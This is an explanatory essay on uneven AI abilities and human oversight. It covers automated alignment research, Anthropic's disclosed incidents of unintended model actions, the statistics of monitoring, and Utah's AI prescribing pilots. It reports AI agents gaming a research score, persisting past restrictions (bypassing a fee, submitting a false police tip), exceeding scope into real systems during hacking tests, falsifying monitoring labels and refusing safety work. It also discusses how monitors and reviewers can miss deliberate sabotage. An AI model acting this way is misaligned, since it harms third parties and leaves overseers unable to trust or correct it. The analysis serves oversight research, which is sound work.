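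A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the winning methods involved cheating. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor was built on the same Claude model as the agents and could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

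In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the closest anyone has come to the plan of having each generation of AI align the next. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit. Opus 4.8 was also only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

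### How far to rely on automated researchers

These results make a good case for handing over to AI the research that can be scored reliably. Carlsmith argues that people have judged ordinary experimental science well, and that AI could do a huge amount of it. Some of that work could improve the methods people use to judge the rest, such as ways of detecting deception. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can often check only by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing work is good.

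Neither trial tested conceptual research. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended problems, and another version of their paper has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). No tests exist yet for new or rare kinds of misbehaviour, so agents working on them have no score to improve.

After the April trial, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 454* that the real question was when AI could set its own research directions, since this was the only meaningful contribution people had still made. Agents in that trial progressed faster when each started from a different direction, because otherwise they converged on a few ideas. By August, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But the agents were choosing among ways to raise a score. People had still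 decided which misbehaviour mattered and how to measure it, and mistakes in those decisions would be the hardest to notice.

### Good behaviour is uneven too

Alignment training can have uneven effects. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

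A likely explanation is that a model can learn the right response to a familiar kind of case without learning the reasons for it, which apply to many situations. The August trial supports this explanation, because methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't generalise, while those developed against several did.

The success with ethical advice doesn't mean developers have solved this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

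Models would have to behave well in safety research as well as in other work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part, which also makes a model less useful as a researcher. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers, and some of the models falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. A good record in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about another, and an average audit score such as 65% or 72% doesn't show where the remaining failures are.

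### Should people push safety uses now?

Toner advises people to push safety uses of AI now, in the hope that these end up among its strongest abilities. This assumes that effort can change where AI is strong. Carlsmith observes that AI is generally much better at tasks where people have tried hard to make it good. The year's evidence also suggests that effort can make a difference, at least where people build a good way to score the work. Claude's proofs used existing test programs, and the two alignment trials depended on scoring systems that the researchers had built. Wen and colleagues expect designing such evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

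Slow work that only people can do should come first, even if the rest can wait for better AI. The best argument for waiting is that next year's AI may do in a week what takes this year's AI months, but that applies to only some of the work. Suppose a project needs 12 months of human work, such as writing specifications, and six months of work that AI will be able to do almost instantly a year from now. A team that starts the human part today will finish in about 12 months, compared with about 24 if it waits a year to start.

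Cyberdefence already has this problem. In an early update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws in open-source code that the model rated as serious. People had carefully assessed 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real. Training more people to check and fix flaws would help sooner than a better model, which would find more flaws but also lengthen the queue for human assessment.

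Building automated safety researchers could speed up the arrival of the AI they are meant to prepare for, because an agent that can raise a safety score can usually raise other scores too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. But AI companies are already automating their capability research, so holding back only on automating safety research would probably make the imbalance worse.

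Giving AI the final judgment on whether a new model is safe is a much worse idea for now, because nobody knows how often people would catch its mistakes. Researchers could start to find out by planting subtle errors in sound alignment papers and counting how many reviewers miss. This test would probably overestimate how many of the AI's mistakes people would catch, since the researchers are likely to plant errors that people know how to find.

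## Claude's unintended actions on real websites

People can be slow to catch an AI's mistakes even when recognising them takes no expert knowledge. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic found out 72 days later.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions Claude had taken on live websites. Some happened during tests, others while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their work. In most cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". For example, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee.

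Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic mentions it only as a recipient of the briefing. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had done very little harm.

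### The false murder tip

Haiku's job was to visit randomly selected webpages, make up example tasks and carry them out. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information, that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch. The website didn't describe a killer, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

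The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. The department saw no sign that anyone had breached its systems, but it still called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Nearly all of the 81-day delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Anthropic then shut down the testing process responsible and told the police on 7 October (8 October, according to a note on its own report). Telling them on 28 September would have cut the delay to 72 days.

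Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. Those tests are fairly easy to pass if the developers already had the cases in mind. The company is changing Claude's training as well, but accepts that alignment training alone isn't enough yet. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

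### Poor judgment or misaligned aims?

Anthropic says Claude apparently wrote the tip as example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its view may change. The details support this. The tip asked the police to get in touch but left no contact details, which makes little sense for a liar but might well happen if a model had to fill in a form and had been told not to enter personal data. The model also had nothing obvious to gain from misleading the police. This looks like very poor judgment, since most people would know without being told that they shouldn't practise on a murder tip line.

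Claude had made similar mistakes in Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which it ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. Toner recounts that when someone offered Claude $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would think about the offer. It also sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes made up the address where customers should send payments. These mistakes lost a little money, and they can be explained without supposing that Claude wanted the shop to fail. The invented address and the invented sighting look like the same fault, in which the model writes something plausible when it needs a fact.

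Persistence is harder to explain by poor judgment alone. A model that gets around a fee may know about the fee but give more weight to finishing the task. If it does this regularly, it has something like an aim, though a mundane one, that its developers didn't intend. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the model knew it was supposed to stop, a clearer rule would not have helped.

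Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. A persistent model is instead trying too hard to do what the user asked. This is still misalignment in the broader sense, because users presumably don't want their work done by any means necessary.

More serious incidents give better evidence about a model's aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude could therefore have acted as it did because it honestly believed the systems were simulated.

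To check this, Anthropic edited the record of one incident so the setting looked more real, and gave it back to Claude Mythos 5. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model. But Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. It called their actions misaligned but narrow.

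The answer is probably "both" for the incidents as a group, but not for each one. The murder tip looks like poor judgment. In the hacking cases, Claude seems to have pursued the goal its developers trained it to pursue, finishing the exercise, and to have given too little weight to anything else.

### Evidence that would separate the two

The edited transcript shows one way to test whether a model has only misjudged its situation, by telling it the facts and seeing whether its behavior changes. Anthropic could repeat the Philadelphia task offline, using a copy of the page with a notice that detectives read every tip. A model that had only failed to consider who would read the tip should no longer submit the form. If it still does, either it doesn't understand why a false tip is harmful or it puts finishing the task ahead of avoiding that harm. Asking it separately whether sending a false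 tip would be wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing what rule violations achieve across many tasks would also help distinguish a persistent model from one with a purpose of its own. We would expect a persistent model to break rules only when doing so helps with the task at hand. If the model had its own purpose, it would sometimes break them when the task doesn't require it, and the violations would serve the same purpose across unrelated tasks, a pattern that one incident can't show.

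As with error incoherence, repeating a task shows how often the model misbehaves but not why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched only three of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

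Concealment would be the strongest sign of a wrong aim, since a model has little reason to hide something it thinks people would accept. Claude did not conceal its actions in the four hacking incidents, but this is only partly reassuring because Anthropic would have been less likely to find any incidents that a model had hidden well.

All of these tests are less informative if the model recognises them. Anthropic left the full results of tests that tempted Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes out of the model's system card, which Willison quotes. The model's output had often mentioned that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation. A model that has spent much of its time in artificial exercises may also mistake a real website for one. Anthropic has made its tests safer by cutting off the internet, but this has probably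 also made them easier to recognise.

Clearer instructions and more context should help a model with poor judgment, but they may do nothing for a model that understands the rules and gives them too little weight. Until developers know which problem a model has, limiting what it can access is the safer choice, because it reduces the harm in either case.

### Why unevenness makes supervision harder

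Melanie Mitchell's warning about judging AI by what it does well applies to supervisors too, because they can't tell from an uneven system's general ability what it will do in a particular field. Claude could find products for its shop, set prices and chat with customers, and none of that would have led a supervisor to check whether it knew its own payment address.

Judging a system by what it does badly is just as risky. GPT-6 Astra can't reliably count objects in a picture, but it breaks into well-defended networks. Somebody who had watched Claude turn down $100 for $15 worth of drinks might have concluded that such systems were too foolish to be dangerous. Supervisors therefore have to decide field by field what a system may do, because one permission for the whole model will be too strict in some fields and too loose in others.

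Written rules also become less effective, because they depend on common sense to fill their gaps. Anthropic gave Haiku five prohibitions, and the murder tip arguably broke none of them, unless a false tip counts as destructive. A person given the same list would have understood its purpose. Anthropic should add a rule about forms, but the next odd action will probably fall outside that rule as well.

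In other ways unevenness makes oversight easier. Whether people can catch a system doing something harmful depends on how well it hides its actions and how well they can inspect them, and hardly at all on its average ability across tasks. A system that was superb at programming but clumsy at deception would be much easier to supervise than one equally good at both. But deception may not be among the weak skills. It draws on writing, which language models practice a great deal, and on predicting what people will believe, which they probably practice a fair amount.

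### When the checker shares the blind spot

AI can check the AI work that people don't have time to supervise, but the blind spots that weaken its reviews of alignment research are a problem here too. For example, a copy of Claude reviewing the record might not flag a practice message to a tip line.

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

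Both miss = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% get through, ten times as many. Testing each checker separately would not distinguish these cases, because each would still miss 5% of errors.

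| Second checker | Errors it misses by itself | Errors both miss | Out of 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Equally good, shares half the first one's misses | 5% | 2.5% | 250 |
| Much worse, independent | 20% | 1% | 100 |

The last row matters most for uneven AI. A checker that misses four times as many errors can be the better partner if it misses different ones. That is a good reason to keep people involved even after AI is the better checker overall, and to use models from more than one developer. Neither choice guarantees that the checkers' errors will be independent, because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and people who work with an AI every day may pick up its habits.

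Two checkers only reduce misses in this way if both look at everything. When there is too much to read, the second usually sees only what the first has picked out. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, and found three of the four hacking incidents. The search overlooked a whole set of transcripts that contained the fourth, which the company discovered in August while gathering material for METR. The discovery shows how preparing for outside scrutiny can turn up something that an internal search has missed. It doesn't show that Claude is lenient towards Claude, since the problem seems to have been which transcripts the search covered.

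Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those. If each stage missed 5% of the serious cases that reached it, the two together would miss 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, about twice as many as a single checker with the same miss rate that read everything.

The search found no other incident as serious as the four. Anthropic found the murder tip 19 days after publishing that result. The two findings are compatible, because an invented tip is much less serious than breaking into somebody's computers, but a search for one kind of failure offers little assurance about others. In July, a spam label on the police website kept the tip from investigators. The label had nothing to do with Anthropic and almost certainly wasn't designed with AI in mind.

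### Keeping people involved for longer

Toner expects that if AI stays uneven, people and AI will keep working in teams for quite a long time, with people compensating for what the AI does badly. She thinks this is probably a good sign for AI control, a safety approach that allows for a powerful system being misaligned and uses other AI systems to monitor and limit it. She also thinks people should pay more attention to how such teams are designed, including how much each side should trust the other.

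Commercial incentives are one reason to agree with her. If AI were better than people at every part of a job, companies would be tempted to drop human checks, which would cost money and seem to add nothing. While AI still needs help, the people providing it are there anyway and may notice when something is wrong. Their presence also lets an organisation extend the AI's permissions gradually, as Utah does in its trial of AI prescribing.

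But people will stay in the work where AI is weak, which isn't necessarily where it is dangerous. Companies have the least commercial reason to keep people in the fields where AI is strongest, including programming and hacking. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Toner's point is therefore stronger for work like managing a university's finances than for some of the work that most needs watching.

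There are also far too many transcripts for people to read. At five minutes each, reading all 481 million would take about 40 million hours, or some 22,000 years of full-time work. Even the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed would take one person more than 400 years. People can set the rules, read samples and judge the hardest cases, but machines will have to select most of what people see. It is therefore important that these machines don't share the weaknesses of the ones they check.

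### Harmless failures can hide a deliberate one

Frequent small failures give people practice at investigating, and the hacking incidents led Anthropic to search far more widely than it had before. But if nearly every odd action turns out to be an accident, people will come to expect accidents and may mistake a deliberate act for one.

In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne reports that Anthropic's own monitoring found that Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs, and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The company found no long-term strategic deception. These rates are upper limits, and the true ones could be much lower, but in 10 million completions they would allow for up to 1,000 circumvented restrictions and up to 20 clear cases of dishonesty.

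Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 such workarounds, of which 999 are harmless persistence and one is deliberate sabotage, and they judge each case correctly 95% of the time. They will probably flag the sabotage, but they will also wrongly flag about 50 harmless cases, so fewer than 2% of the flagged cases will be sabotage. After clearing several dozen harmless cases, a tired reviewer might well clear the sabotage too, particularly since "it was only trying to finish the task" would believably explain every case.

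The 95% is probably generous as well. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic defined "sabotage" as a model's autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excluded lesser faults such as flattering users. That definition is reasonable, but nobody knows what an action will lead to when it has only just happened. A reviewer has to guess from a record that might look the same whether the action was sabotage or a lesser fault.

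Reducing the number of harmless failures is therefore worth more than the harm it prevents. If there were 100 workarounds instead of 1,000, and one was still deliberate, the same reviewers would raise about five false alarms, and roughly one alarm in six would be real. Anthropic's changes to Claude's training may bring the number down. But people would find fewer failures if the model respected limits more or if its failures became harder to see, and nobody could tell from the count alone which had happened.

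## Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Claude Haiku 4.5 could send its false murder tip because its task let it fill in almost any form it came across. Utah has given an AI system from Nolla Health a much narrower job. Since October 2026, it has been allowed to prescribe acne creams and gels from a short list to adults in the state without a doctor's visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

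The system works from photographs of the patient's face and a fixed set of medical questions. It is not allowed to prescribe pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

Doctors check the system less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards (on the same day, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). After that, doctors review a sample each week.

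The state instead says that two doctors independently approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. Reviews then become weekly, and later a monthly audit covers at least 10% of prescriptions. A serious failure at any point brings back full review.

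### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in the first n prescriptions. If the true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

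| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 prescription in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first stage can therefore expose a system that gets 1 prescription in 20 badly wrong, but it could easily miss a system that gets 1 in 100 badly wrong. One error among 500 cases raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.9%. The bound also assumes that the reviewers notice every error, and it doubles if they notice only half.

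Nolla says that before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate they would disagree with up to 20 of the first 500 prescriptions, but some of those disagreements might only be about which of two suitable creams to try first. The state is right to count missed hard stops separately from agreement with doctors, because a system could match doctors' decisions 99% of the time and still prescribe to a pregnant patient it should have turned away.

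The 3/n rule also requires the cases so far to be a random sample of those to come. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, a clean record puts the upper bound for dark-skinned patients at 26%, not 3%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for such small numbers.) The leading models' errors on easy questions cluster in a few families of questions, mostly ones with pictures, so a system that reads photographs might well have a weakness with one group of patients. The first patients are also unlikely to include many people who lie to get a medicine they shouldn't have. There may be more of them once people learn which answers work.

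A model update restarts the count, because the record covers only the old version. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company, the office and the state's licensing division to approve changes to the safety protocol in writing. But an update could change the model's decisions without changing the protocol.

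Restarting needn't mean waiting for another 500 patients. Nolla's system works from photographs and fixed questions, so the company could run the new version on the stored cases and have doctors review only the decisions that changed. If no decisions changed, the 0.6% bound would also apply to the new version, provided the developers hadn't trained it on those cases. This would be harder with a chatbot, since a new version might ask the patient different questions.

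### The older pilot and its critics

The acne pilot has only a two-month record, but since January 2026 Utah has also let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The trial covers about 190 medicines, for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and a renewal costs $4. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests up to September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic says its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed.

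About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

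Utah at first let Doctronic move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but has since corrected the rule to require 250 in each group of medicines. If 250 error-free cases were spread evenly over a hypothetical ten groups, each group would have only 25, and the upper bound on each group's error rate would be 11%. With 250 error-free cases in each group, the bound would be 1.2%.

Doctors have been the main critics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and that 11 of its members called on the state to stop it. The board's head, Alan Smith, pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Eric Bressman, a professor of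 medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that the AI must refer complex cases, and those with conflicting information, to a physician. This rule helps if the patient mentions the ulcer or the AI asks about it. The state also removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' fears for their income. They may well have such fears, but Smith's point about blood thinners doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Her point also reveals a gap in the company's figures, which could miss harm that appears months after a wrong renewal, when nobody is still reviewing the case.

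The law professor Sara Gerke raises a separate legal criticism. Utah can set aside its own rules but not federal ones, and she asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration. The state says its pilots don't interfere with the agency's powers, but that doesn't answer whether the system needed permission.

### Supporting radiologists and diagnosing alone

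Utah's trial keeps a doctor in every decision during its first stage but not in its later stages. There is good evidence for the first arrangement in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In one group, two radiologists read each image, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other, software scored each image for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

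Radiologists working with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026). Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no worse. In interim results, AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

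The software decided which images got a second reader but never cleared a woman by itself, so a radiologist could still spot a cancer that the software had scored low. Savings of this size are therefore possible without giving the AI the final decision.

Microsoft tested the opposite arrangement. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked separately through simulated cases. Each case began with a short description of a patient, and the AI or the doctor then asked questions, ordered tests and named a diagnosis. In a 2025 version of the study, a language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. MAI-DxO also used a language model to play a panel of doctors, one of whom listed possible diagnoses while another looked for evidence against the most likely one.

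On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%, as Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026).

These gaps are far larger than the one in the Swedish trial, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen to patients. Somebody had already examined each patient and written up the findings. Journals also choose cases with interesting answers, whereas many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, and a system used to looking for rare diseases might order too many tests for them. The emergency cases only partly answer this objection. A generalist with a baffling patient would also normally ask a specialist. Still, the results are a strong reason to run a trial with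 real patients, with doctors checking the AI's conclusions at first.

### Why people trust AI in the wrong places

Checking helps only if the person doing it can tell when to doubt the AI. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues tested this in the 2023 study that gave the jagged frontier its name. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

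About half of the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12% more of the 18 subtasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that consultants would get the wrong answer from the spreadsheet unless they also paid attention to interviews with the company's staff. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the introduction.

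The introduction was meant to help, but it may instead have made people more confident in the tool. The consultants had little else to judge its answers by, because GPT-4's wrong advice was as fluent as its good advice. In a follow-up, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo and colleagues found that when consultants checked or challenged GPT-4's answers, the model often produced further arguments for those answers. Current models could probably solve the brand problem, so the study shows little about where AI fails today. It is still good evidence that skilled people can fail to notice when they have moved from a task AI does well to one it does badly.

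Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with an AI they doubt. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient against the radiologist, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. In a later study, roughly three quarters of people blamed a radiologist who looked at the image only after the AI had flagged it, but 53% blamed one who had also looked at it beforehand. A doctor who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's is also less likely to repeat its mistakes.

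### Gans's model of hidden reliability

The economist Joshua Gans shows in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that unevenness causes trouble even if nobody is careless. Users in his model know how good an AI is on average but can't tell how reliable it is on their particular question.

Gans places all possible questions along a line. The right answer drifts randomly up and down as one moves along it, so neighbouring questions have similar answers. The AI knows the answer at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known points on either side. In a gap of length L between two known points, its expected squared error at a distance x from one end is

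V(x) = σ² · x(L − x) / L

where σ² measures how quickly the right answer varies. The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it averages σ²L/6 over the gap.

If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ long, which suggests an average error of σ²/(6λ). But long gaps take up more of the line, so a question chosen at random is more likely to fall in one. In the same way, someone who turns up at a bus stop at random will tend to arrive during one of the longer intervals between buses. The gap around a random question is 2/λ long on average, and the error that users meet is therefore

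Average error = σ² / (3λ)

This is twice what you would expect from the average gap. A larger model with twice as many known points has half the average error, but the relative sizes of its gaps are as unequal as before.

The main result is that users who can see the AI's gaps benefit from it even when its average error is too high to justify using it blindly. Without that knowledge, users have to decide from the average error whether to use the AI for everything or for nothing.

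Suppose a right answer saves $10 and a wrong one costs $100. On 80% of tasks the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and on the other 20% it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is 11.6%, so a user who relies on it for everything loses $2.76 per task on average (0.884 × 10 − 0.116 × 100). A user who relies on the same AI only for the first group gains $7.80 on each of those tasks, or $6.24 averaged over all tasks.

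Real tasks don't lie along a line, and real users may also be wrong about the average. The result still explains why a pilot confined to mild acne can be more useful than a much larger study of an AI's general medical ability. The AI's average reliability across such a narrow field is close to its reliability on a particular case, which is what the user needs to know.

### What to allow and how closely to check

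Regulators and employers should therefore approve a model for specific tasks rather than as a whole. Utah already does this, with each agreement covering one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. Nolla would not gain permission to prescribe pills by doing well with acne creams, and Doctronic could still be allowed to renew asthma inhalers if it did badly with blood thinners. This approach works less well for agents on the open web, where nobody can list the tasks in advance.

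How much evidence a task needs depends on what an error would cost. A doctor's review before the AI acts is worth having if

(error rate) × (share of errors the review catches) × (cost of an error) > cost of the review

If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, and the AI is wrong once in 200 cases, reviewing pays only when an error costs more than $5,000. A rash from an acne cream costs far less. A serious bleed might cost $500,000, so review would pay off even if the AI were wrong only once in 10,000 cases.

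Reviewing a prescription afterwards can replace reviewing it in advance only if a mistake can be undone. If a doctor finds the next day that a cream was unsuitable, the patient can stop using it, but an unsuitable blood thinner may already have caused lasting harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies much the same principle. It asks for more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo, and it has so far kept controlled substances and emergency care out of its prescribing pilots.

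Sampling should continue for as long as the AI is in use, because patients, cameras and models all change. If the error rate rose to 2%, doctors who reviewed 20 random cases a week would have a 33% chance of seeing an error in the first week and about a 95% chance within eight weeks. The refill pilot is weaker here. Nonalgorithmic reports that after doctors have reviewed 250 requests in a group of medicines in advance and another 1,000 afterwards, the AI calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. An error that doesn't trigger those rules won't reach a clinician that way. The state also audits the companies, which could fill the gap if its audits include a random sample of renewals.

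Utah may soon put some of this into law. Under a draft of 24 November for the 2027 session, a review would be "meaningful" only if a clinician judges the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect. Nonalgorithmic lists arrangements that would not count, including checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician who has too little time. An AI that prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and the company behind it could face malpractice claims as any doctor can. These rules would apply to the acne system as soon as it left its first stage. The draft doesn't forbid sampling, but it would stop a company from presenting sampling as a doctor's decision.

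All this caution can also harm patients. A cheap renewal that takes a minute matters to someone who has no car or can't take time off work, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment may be harmed without anyone blaming a regulator. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said in July that Doctronic's system had been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial cases to doctors. Demanding 3,000 clean cases instead of 500 would cut the upper bound from 0.6% to 0.1%, but at 20 reviews a day, it would take doctors 150 days instead of 25. Requiring an AI to be nearly free of error could also keep a worse alternative in place. MAI-DxO was wrong in about a fifth of the emergency cases, while the physicians were wrong in more than half.

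That is a good argument for loosening checks once the evidence is in, and for trying AI first where mistakes do little harm. It is a weaker argument for skipping the early stages, which are short compared with the years a system might be in use. Loosening checks also requires evidence of benefit, which the state did not yet have in its early report on the refill pilot because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Reviewers should sample the AI's refusals as well as its prescriptions, so that they learn how many patients it turned away for no good reason. Utah could also run a randomized trial, as the Swedish researchers did. It could assign willing acne patients at random to the AI or to an ordinary appointment, then compare how soon they got treatment, how well it worked and how many had side effects.
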